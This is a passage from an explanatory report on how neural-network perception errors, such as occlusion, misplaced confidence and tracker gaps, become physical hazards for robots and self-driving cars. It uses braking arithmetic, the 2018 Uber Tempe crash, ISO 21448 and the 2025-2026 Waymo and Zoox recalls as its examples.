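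Researchers also disagree about how well the simple sum describes a deep network. A common nonlinear step is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same ReLUs output zero, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula, but the formula changes when any ReLU switches. Goodfellow and colleagues supposed that networks are close to linear around any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by following straight lines away from an image, and found that even short lines crossed many linear regions, each with its own formula. Lines towards deliberately misleading images crossed more regions than lines in random directions did. The worked example still holds because it concerns only the last layer, where the sum is exact. However, one can't predict where the whole network's decision will flip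 by measuring how sensitive it is at the current image.

### Cues that are not the object

A lead can also collapse because one large contribution disappears. Suppose "pedestrian" leads by 2.0, which gives a confidence of 0.88. Features that respond to the head contribute 2.5 to that lead, and everything else contributes a total of −0.5. If a road sign hides the head, the lead drops to −0.5 and the confidence to 0.38, even though most of the body is still visible.

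Training does nothing to prevent such lopsided evidence, because it rewards any feature that separates the labelled classes, whether or not a person would regard it as part of the object. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs largely overlapped with its features for cats, because the task had never required it to tell the two apart. By the same reasoning, a network trained only to separate cars from trucks may label a dog a truck with high confidence if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

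Cheng and colleagues gave an early formal measure of how concentrated the evidence is, using the moving patch described in the previous section. Let H be the set of patch positions that push the network's probability for the right class below a chosen cut-off, and B the set of positions that cover some of the object. Their occlusion-sensitivity metric is

|H ∩ B| / |B|

where the bars count positions. For the pedestrian described there, it is 5/30, or 0.17. A high value means that a small obstacle almost anywhere on the object could cause a miss. A companion metric divides by |H| instead, to show how much of the sensitive area is on the object at all. Both metrics depend on the cut-off and the size of the patch. A low occlusion-sensitivity score can also be misleading if the few sensitive positions fall on a part that street furniture often hides, so Cheng and colleagues recommend testing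 those parts separately.

More recent detectors accept a written description of what to find, but their evidence for it can come from a different object. Yuanzhi He (2026), in *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation*, tested three of these detectors in a robot-arm simulator. He placed a target such as a milk carton behind 3, 6, 9 or 12 other food items and counted how many of its pixels the camera could see. The target was visible in every scene with three items in front of it and in 12% of scenes with twelve.

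| Detector | Mean confidence, 3 items | Mean confidence, 12 items | Confident detections on the target, 3 items | Confident detections on the target, 12 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.40 | 0.39 | 29% | 0% |
| OWLv2 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 100% | 0% |
| SAM 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

Grounding DINO's confidence hardly changed as the target was hidden, because similar objects nearby kept the score high. The box landed on one of those objects instead, so the decision switched from one object to another without the score crossing a threshold. When He arranged the other items in a ring around the target, the share of scenes with a confident detection fell from 100% to about 40%, even though the target stayed in view.

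The scores of OWLv2 and SAM 3 fell as the target disappeared, which is more useful. But when the threshold was low enough for OWLv2 to return a detection in 95% of the scenes where the target was visible, it also returned one in 95% of the most cluttered scenes.

Real video gave a similar result for Grounding DINO. In 138 frames where the visible part of an object had shrunk to less than 30% of its usual area, the detector returned a confident box in 99% of them, and 94% of those boxes missed the object. Some of the objects may have been farther away rather than hidden, so the video is weaker evidence about occlusion than the simulation. All of these tests involved finding one particular object. A robot that only needs to avoid all pedestrians, without telling them apart, would be less affected by this kind of confusion, though it could still miscount them.

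### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network's confidence need not fall as its inputs become less like its training data.

A ReLU network has only finitely many linear regions, so an input scaled by a growing factor α eventually stays in one of them. Inside that region, every logit is a constant plus a term proportional to α. The gap between the largest of these terms and the rest grows without limit, so the confidence approaches 1. A theorem establishes this for almost every starting input, under a mild condition that ordinary trained networks should meet. For example, if a pedestrian logit leads the only other logit by 0.4 and the constants are negligible, multiplying the input by ten raises the lead to 4 and the confidence from 0.60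 to 0.98, even though the input contains no more evidence of a pedestrian than before.

Pixels have a maximum value, though, so images cannot be scaled up without limit, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. To see what happens in practice, they scaled up images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. After they clipped the scaled pixels to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still produced a confidence above 95%.

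The results on unfamiliar photographs matter more here than those on noise, because noise looks nothing like a street. A network trained on ten classes of small photographs had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.74 on classrooms. The house numbers and classrooms belonged to none of the ten classes, so confidence should have fallen much further, towards the 0.10 that an even spread over the classes would give.

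Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more reassuring pattern across eight datasets. The further the test inputs were from the training data, the closer the network's output came to a fixed answer, the one that would be best on average without using the input. For a classifier, that answer is how common each class was in training. They traced this drift to the size of the network's internal features. Unfamiliar inputs matched the patterns in the later layers less well, so the features shrank from layer to layer until the constants built into the network dominated the output.

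The two findings are compatible because Hein and colleagues enlarged the input, which enlarged the features, while Kang and colleagues rotated images, added noise or switched to sketches, which shrank the features. In the two-class example, shrinking a lead of 4 to 0.4 lowers the confidence from 0.98 back to 0.60. Kang and colleagues also report exceptions, including deliberately misleading inputs, and do not claim to know exactly when the pattern holds. Low confidence is therefore informative when it occurs, but high confidence is poor evidence that an input is familiar. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) notes this weakness in monitors that rely on the network's output.

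Most of the candidate boxes that a detector examines contain no object. If detectors drift toward a fixed answer as classifiers do, which Kang and colleagues did not test, that answer would be close to "nothing here". This is a cautious estimate of probability, but it is dangerous for a robot, which could treat an occupied pavement as clear.

### What happens to a weakened detection

Further software stands between the detector and the planner, and it can turn a modest fall in a score into a longer disappearance. Detectors tend to produce several overlapping boxes for each object, so many of them apply non-maximum suppression. The procedure keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the boxes that remain. Bodla, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Soft-NMS*, write the rule as

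new score = s if overlap < N, and 0 if overlap ≥ N

where s is the weaker box's score and N is the limit, 0.3 by default in the detectors they tested. They illustrate the trouble with two horses standing close together, which score 0.95 and 0.80. The second horse's box overlaps the first too much, so its score drops from 0.80 to zero. Likewise, when one pedestrian walks partly behind another, the one at the back can vanish as the overlap goes from 0.29 to 0.31, however high the score.

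Bodla and colleagues proposed keeping the weaker detection but lowering its score, either in proportion to the overlap or along a smooth curve. This raised average precision by 1.1 to 1.7 points on two standard datasets, but the later threshold remains. With an overlap of 0.5, the proportional rule lowers the second horse's score from 0.80 to 0.40, and a robot with a threshold of 0.5 would still discard that detection.

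Next comes the tracker, which keeps one track per object. Trackers can bridge short gaps, but older designs discarded low-scoring boxes before they tried. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *ByteTrack*, show a person whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.1 over three frames as someone else passes in front. With a threshold of 0.5, the track disappears in the second frame. Their tracker works in two steps instead:

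1. It predicts where each tracked object should be now, and matches the high-scoring boxes to those predictions.
2. It compares any tracks left over with the low-scoring boxes, and accepts a box that overlaps a prediction well enough. It discards the other low-scoring boxes as background.

The change cut the number of times one existing tracker switched an object's identity from 528 to 144 on a standard test. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes this tracker and its derivatives as central to the field. With this method, a box that scores 0.4 counts as a person only if it matches an existing track, so a pedestrian who is half hidden from the first frame onward gets no benefit. When a track finds no match in either step, the tracker stores it for 30 frames but leaves it out of the output, so the object disappears from the planner's input at once.

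Trackers can also lengthen a gap in detection. *Albireo* (2026) explains that some trackers delete a track after a single missed detection and then require several new detections before they report the object again. If a tracker requires three, one missed frame leaves the object unreported for three frames, or 0.3 seconds at ten frames a second. *Albireo* avoids this by keeping a track that recently had high confidence for up to two missed frames. *ByteTraX* (2026) reports that broken tracks and changed identities remain common in standard ByteTrack when confidence fluctuates.

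None of this helps much when detections fail repeatedly. Feldman and colleagues ran three trackers, including ByteTrack, on their footage of flashing lights, and none made up for the lost detections. *LOVON* (2025) describes a different remedy for a legged robot whose camera shakes as it runs. The software replaces each badly blurred frame with the last sharp one and averages the confidence over several frames. This raised the share of usable frames by about 15%, but the robot then acts on slightly older images.

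### Gradual decline, and what training changes

Test results often decline smoothly even when individual decisions change abruptly. Suppose the leads in 1,000 images are spread evenly between 0 and 4, and a light haze lowers every lead by 0.4. About 100 decisions flip. Slightly thicker haze lowers the leads by another 0.4 and flips another 100. Each of these images changes its label suddenly, but accuracy falls by ten percentage points at a time. The declines with brightness and fog in the earlier sections are also averages, so they give little indication of how abruptly the network will stop detecting a given pedestrian. Outputs that are quantities, such as a distance or a steering angle, tend to drift because they have no winning label to switch, though the effect can still be abrupt if a later component compares them with a limit.

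Developers can enlarge the leads through augmentation, which adds altered copies of images to the training set. Feldman and colleagues added artificial emergency lights to about 27,500 night-time images and trained detectors on them. This training, combined with a second network that removes flare, raised two detectors' average confidence on real footage by 0.20 and their lowest scores by 0.33.

Training on altered images helps only if the alterations resemble the ones that cause errors. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on misleading images they had generated, its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise left it at around 90%. The network trained on misleading images still had an average confidence of 81.4% when it made a mistake. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise, including the most misleading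 noise they could find near each noise sample. For the network trained on small photographs, average confidence on images of house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, but on photographs of other everyday objects it stayed at 0.76.

Kang and colleagues tried to make use of the drift towards a fixed answer. They gave a network the option to abstain and trained it to predict the reward for each choice, which was +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess would earn −3.5 on average, so the best fixed answer is to abstain. As inputs became less familiar, the network abstained more often, although it had seen no such inputs in training.

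Broad pretraining exposes larger models to more kinds of scenes, so fewer inputs are unfamiliar. But these models still choose between classes and apply thresholds, and all three detectors in He's tests were pretrained. Li and colleagues argue that scale does not remove the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar things. In the robot-arm tests of the previous section, changed lighting barely affected the extensively pretrained π0.5, but the last increase in blur eliminated nearly all of its remaining success.

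## How does a perception error become a physical hazard?

When a pedestrian drops off a robot's list of objects, the error becomes dangerous only if the robot keeps acting on the wrong list until it no longer has room to stop. A car reaches that point much sooner than a delivery robot on a pavement, so most of the arithmetic below uses a car.

### From the missed detection to the brakes

Suppose a car is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a pedestrian who is standing in its lane, and the detector misses them. The error passes through four stages:

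1. The tracker may carry the pedestrian's last known position forward for a few frames, or it may drop them from its output at once.
2. The prediction software estimates where each tracked object will go next. It makes no estimate for an object that the tracker does not report.
3. The planner finds the lane clear and keeps the speed at 15 m/s.
4. The controller holds that speed, so the brakes stay off.

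*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reports that the tracker loses a car stopped ahead after nine consecutive missed detections, and that five more lead to a crash. At 30 frames a second, those 14 frames would last less than half a second.

The delay can also outlast the gap in detection. In simulated motorway driving, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found that when the vehicle ahead went undetected for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated it as a new object when it reappeared. Braking then began an average of 0.6 seconds later than normal.

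Braking from speed v at a steady deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a). At 15 m/s and 6 m/s², that is 225/12, or 18.75 m. Each second without a detection adds 15 m, and a single lost frame at 30 frames a second adds 0.5 m. If the detector should have reported the pedestrian at distance R, the longest gap the car can afford is

T = R/v − v/(2a)

ignoring any delay in the software and brakes. For a pedestrian 25 m away, T is 0.42 seconds, or 12 whole frames. After 12 missed frames the car stops 25 cm short of the pedestrian. After 13 it hits them at 1.7 m/s, and after 30 at 10.2 m/s.

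Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate instead how hard a car would have to brake at each moment of a miss. For a stationary object, their formula reduces to

a = v² / (2(R − v × t))

where t is the delay between sensor and brakes, which they set at 0.3 seconds. The table applies it to a car at 15 m/s that should have detected a pedestrian 40 m away.

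| Time without a detection | Distance left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 3.2 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 32.5 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 25 m | 5.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 17.5 m | 8.7 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 10 m | 20.5 m/s² |

Kaul and colleagues classify braking above 6 m/s² as an emergency and assume a car can brake at no more than 10 m/s². The first half-second of the missed detection raises the required deceleration by less than 1 m/s², but the last half-second raises it from hard braking to well beyond the car's limit.

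### Which misses matter

A detector that finds a pedestrian in 90% of frames misses 30 of the 300 frames in ten seconds. At 15 m/s, a car travels half a metre during each isolated miss, but 15 m if all 30 misses are consecutive. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a simulation to study this difference. They replaced the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, with a perfect list of objects from which they randomly removed entries. They could set the share of time an object was missing separately from the average length of each gap. They reasoned that losing track of an object for one long interval may matter more than the average error over the same time.

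Misses can persist from frame to frame because successive frames share the same conditions, such as dusk, fog or a parked van. If misses were independent, long gaps would almost never happen. With a 10% chance of a miss in each frame, the chance of missing all 13 frames in a given run would be one in ten trillion. Sinha and colleagues point out that developers shuffle training images from many trips and kinds of weather, while a vehicle on a single trip will probably meet only one kind. They therefore distinguish sporadic errors, which a robot may tolerate, from the consistent errors that unfamiliar conditions cause.

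The timing of the gap also matters. In one simulated crash in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Apollo detected a pedestrian only 45% of the time during the last four seconds. Detection became continuous about half a second before impact, too late to prevent the crash. *CoPEM* (2022) reports 3,000 simulated runs with a partly hidden pedestrian. Later detections left less distance, but some still left enough to stop.

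Many missed objects are not near the robot's path. Kaul and colleagues applied their measures to three detection systems on two sets of recorded drives, and 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The share above the thresholds still overstates the danger, because their test for a possible collision ignores lanes. In one dataset, roughly 90% of the missed cars they scored as critical were off the vehicle's path. The recordings also cannot show how a planner would have responded. In one case, the software missed a car directly ahead for 38 frames, and the required braking reached the 10 m/s² limit. A gentle swerve would have avoided that car if the next lane was free.

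The software can also detect an object but misjudge its distance or speed. If it places a pedestrian 10 m too far away, the car brakes late, just as it would after a missed detection. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) therefore groups such errors with missed detections.

A second sensor may reveal the error, but the software then needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of pedestrians, independently. If the car brakes when either sensor reports someone, it misses one pedestrian in 10,000, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both sensors. If it brakes only when both do, it misses about 2% of pedestrians. Assuming independence would be optimistic for a camera and a lidar, since a van or thick fog can hide a pedestrian from both.

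Some newer systems train perception and planning together, and their planners receive internal features as well as a list of objects. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the planner in one such system still gave weight to road users that the tracker had missed. A planner can therefore have information about an object that is missing from the list.

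### The same input, two robots

Sinha and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge out-of-distribution data by their effect on the robot's whole task, not only by the accuracy of one network. Their main example is a delivery drone. The drone is unlikely to collide with a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed, even if it fails to detect it. But if the drone is flying fast and misses a nearby tree in a single image, it may have no time to turn away.

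The formula for T roughly shows how much the hazard depends on the robot. If the network misses the pedestrian 25 m away for one second, the car hits the pedestrian at 10.2 m/s. With the same input and the same mistake, a delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s and braking at 1.5 m/s² would stop in time, since it could go about 16 seconds without detecting the pedestrian. The car would also stop in time at half its speed, where it could go 2.7 seconds, more than six times as long as before.

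The available fallback also depends on the robot. A household robot arm that recognises an object as unfamiliar can leave it alone, but a drone that can no longer rely on its camera still has to land, and it needs to avoid places such as busy roads.

Sinha and colleagues argue for this view but don't test it. Applying it also makes more work for developers, who can measure a network's accuracy once on a fixed set of images but have to reassess its effect on safety for each robot, speed and task.

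### Tempe, March 2018

The best-documented case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s).

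| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
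| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Uber's sensors detected the woman crossing the road from more than 100 m away, but the perception software kept changing its label for her. Uber's prediction rules turned this error into a wrong predicted path. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her past positions. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along that lane. It therefore predicted that a woman walking steadily across the road would either stay still or move in the same direction as the traffic. The software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing only if the pedestrian was near a crosswalk.

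At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner chose to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and a collision was imminent. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could build up no faster than 5 m/s³. If avoiding a crash required exceeding these limits, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the one-second pause, the car still could not avoid her within the limits, so the system sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph (17.4 m/s).

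The logged speeds imply that about 22 m remained when the system recognised the emergency. Stopping from 19.3 m/s takes about 27 m at the car's braking limit of 7 m/s², so it could not have stopped in time. Braking at 7 m/s² immediately would still have cut the impact speed to about 8 m/s. The car could not do this either, because its braking could increase at no more than 5 m/s³ and would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

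Uber had also removed other protections. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking system, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors, and the braking system avoided the collision in 17. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The operator that night was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

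The NTSB did not establish whether the scene was out of distribution for Uber's networks. The scene was foreseeable, though, because Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and operators told investigators that they routinely saw people crossing away from crosswalks.

By the end of 2018, Uber had changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the object's label changed, to account for people crossing anywhere, and to brake even when braking could only make an impact less severe. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. Incidents from 2025 and 2026 are better evidence than this crash of how current robots fail.

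### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

No part of Uber's driving system reported a fault in Tempe. The standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers hazards of this kind and complements an older standard for faults in a vehicle's electronics and software.

A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the design that can contribute to hazardous behaviour. ISO distinguishes an insufficiency of specification, where the requirements are wrong or incomplete, from a performance insufficiency, where the technology is not capable enough. A triggering condition is a condition in a scenario that activates the weakness. For a delivery robot trained only in daylight, poor detection in low light is a performance insufficiency and dusk is the triggering condition. The network then produces a wrong list of detected objects, which is an output insufficiency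 and may lead to hazardous behaviour by the robot as a whole.

In Tempe, the triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The unstable labels were a performance insufficiency, and the rule that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks was an insufficiency of specification. Better training images might have fixed the labels but not the rule. The ISO standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention, and counts a system's inability to detect or mitigate it as another insufficiency. Uber had a camera facing the operator, but its supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

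Schotschneider and colleagues use "functional insufficiency" for failures of neural networks, including errors on out-of-distribution inputs. ISO uses the term more broadly, to also cover limitations in a planner's rules, a sensor's range and the requirements.

ISO uses "hazard" a little differently from the definition given earlier, to mean a potential source of harm created by the vehicle's behaviour, such as a failure to brake. The person in the road is part of the scenario, which contributes to the harm but is not its source.

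### Stopping for something that is not there

In ISO's example of a triggering condition, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The main danger is then a rear-end collision. If a car travelling at 15 m/s brakes at 6 m/s² because of a false detection, and a second car is following 15 m behind at the same speed, the second driver might take 1.5 seconds to react and then brake equally hard. The cars would collide with a speed difference of 9 m/s. If the false detection lasts only 0.2 seconds, the first car loses just 1.2 m/s and the second driver may barely notice.

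The NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, but the NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed unnecessary braking. Swerving around an object that isn't there can be worse than braking for it, because the car may enter an occupied lane.

Kaul and colleagues measure the severity of a phantom by multiplying its duration by the average braking it would require. One phantom in their recordings lasted 19 seconds. The required braking was gentle, at most 1.6 m/s², but the total came to 7.2 m/s. The car was travelling at only about 8 m/s, so a planner that braked for the phantom throughout might have brought the car almost to a halt.

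Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. In the same tests, a system that combined camera and lidar produced 3,440 phantom cars and missed 3,865 real ones, while an older lidar-only system produced 36,239 phantom cars and missed 3,252 real ones. The comparison is imperfect because Kaul and colleagues applied the same confidence threshold to both systems, and a given score does not mean the same thing in each. Uber accepted a similar trade-off with its one-second pause, which delayed braking to reduce false alarms. After removing the pause, Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then its test cars were driving at no more than 25 mph.

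## What has happened to robots in service, and have the fixes held?

Unlike Uber's test car in Tempe, the robotaxis that Waymo and Zoox now run in US cities have no human operator on board, so only the car itself or remote staff can catch a perception error. Much of the public record of their failures comes from recall reports, which manufacturers must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. In these recalls, the company usually updates the software on cars it already owns.

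The manufacturers write these reports themselves and tend to describe what a car did in more detail than why. Zoox and Waymo left the form's field for the cause empty in all four of the reports used most below, though Waymo explained some causes elsewhere in the text. Neither company mentioned training data in any of the four, so readers can only infer whether an input was out of distribution.

### Smoke over a fire scene

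On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Amazon's subsidiary Zoox drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. No cones marked off the area. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote operator guided it backwards, and first responders then placed cones across two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt. Zoox gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), when it recalled all 105 of its vehicles because the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week before the company announced the recall, the top US auto safety official had complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews.

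Of the recent cases, this one looks most like a perception error caused by an unusual input. The hard, late braking suggests that the car detected something only once it was close. Thick smoke also fits the definition of covariate shift, since the fire engines and people behind it were presumably of familiar kinds. But Zoox described its update as enhancing an "existing capability" to detect smoke, so its engineers had already considered smoke and may have included it in their training images. A missing rule could also have contributed. A careful driver slows down for smoke across the road without knowing what is behind it, but a car could recognise smoke perfectly well and still have no rule to slow down for it.

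Zoox first tightened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, then released new software on 15 July, 25 days after the incident. It searched its records and found no other event of this kind, which makes the fix hard to judge. The recalled software had been on public roads for 58 days when the incident happened. If the true rate were one event per 58 days, the chance of another 58 days without one would be exp(−1), or 37%, even if Zoox had changed nothing. The chance of having no event falls to 5% only over a period of about 174 days, and a rate estimated from a single event could easily be several times too high or too low.

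### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had enough incidents in closed freeway lanes to test whether a fix worked. The spring figures below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn figures come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which took them from the documents for a later recall.

| Dates in 2026 | Incidents listed | What happened | What followed |
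|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo had made operational changes |
| 18 May | 7 | Cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | New limits, then a recall of 3,871 cars and new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cars entered closed lanes | |
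| 9 November | 3 | Cars entered closed lanes | A California ban, a national halt to freeway driving and a second recall |

In the first recall, Waymo attributed the problem to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". This leaves open which part of the software failed. The planner was at fault if a car recognised the cones but drove between them to avoid a hazard in its own lane, whereas perception was at fault if the car did not recognise the closure. Waymo was more definite about Phoenix, writing that the cars "did not recognize" the signs.

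Cones and closure signs are common on roads, so there is little sign that the cars met an unfamiliar kind of object. The arrangement may have been unusual, which would make these corner cases in the older engineering sense of familiar conditions in a rare combination. Waymo could also have given the cars some of the missing information without relying on cameras, because the Phoenix closures were planned in advance. Its remedy included better ways to identify planned construction zones.

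The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update. The cars then entered closed lanes at least 11 more times in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Waymo had listed 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The update therefore left a good part of the problem in place, but these counts cannot show whether it lowered the rate, because Waymo did not give the number of freeway miles, restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and was expanding its fleet.

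Fifteen of the 24 listed incidents happened on three days. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a work zone that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at the same place. An estimate of fleet risk that treats each car's errors as independent will understate the chance of several cars entering the same work zone in one night.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a spokesperson who called the driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents followed earlier corrective actions. The order also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Waymo responded that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions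 or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The second recall covers 4,488 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that in late November Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways.

### When the car saw the danger and still went on

In several other recalls, the perception software seems to have worked. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and carried on. The flood may have been rare in the training data, but the error was in how the car responded after detecting it. Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain, using weather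 controls and map changes to keep 3,791 cars away from fast roads that might flood. This kind of fix can work immediately because it requires no retraining, but it does not make the car better at handling an unexpected flood.

A recall filed on the same day as the second freeway recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal describes a collision in which a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Together, these accounts suggest that the car stopped following the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, much as a tracker can lose a pedestrian who walks behind a van. If so, the occlusion was the triggering condition, and the weakness was that the software did not retain an instruction it had already recognized. Waymo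 finished updating its cars on 6 November, too recently to judge whether the fix has worked.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses, and a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that release, the software in a car waiting for a bus sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the road.

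The errors were in prediction and planning. Nothing here suggests an unfamiliar input or a missed detection, since a yellow bus with flashing lights is easy to recognise and the cars had already reacted to it. A monitor that compared camera images with the training data would probably not have raised an alert at any point. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the behaviour. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, it sent all 3,067 affected cars a correction that prioritised staying stopped for the bus over clearing the way.

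Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Another followed on 12 January 2026. This time, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Designers of cautious systems usually recommend stopping to ask when unsure, as the car did, but the human gave the wrong answer. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported a further case in Austin on 25 March.

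In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a past remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. This is strong evidence against any claim that the fix solved the problem, but the fix may still have helped. The update ended only eight weeks after the first known incident, and far more time has passed since, so most incidents could fall after the update even if it had cut the weekly rate sharply. The January case also had a different immediate cause from the one Waymo had corrected. NHTSA will try to establish what caused the later incidents but has not yet reached a finding.

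### Hidden people and blinded cameras

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that the girl got out of the last car in a queue of five and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV stopped ahead. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked. Waymo told NHTSA that her injuries were minor.

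A child stepping out between parked cars near a school is a familiar danger, and nothing published so far suggests that the network failed to recognise the girl once she was visible. Speed matters more here than recognition. With the previous section's braking of 6 m/s² and 0.3-second delay, a car needs about 7.1 m to stop from 17 mph and 3.0 m from 10 mph. If the girl came into view 5 m ahead, perfect detection would have prevented the collision at 10 mph but not at 17 mph. NHTSA and the NTSB are still investigating.

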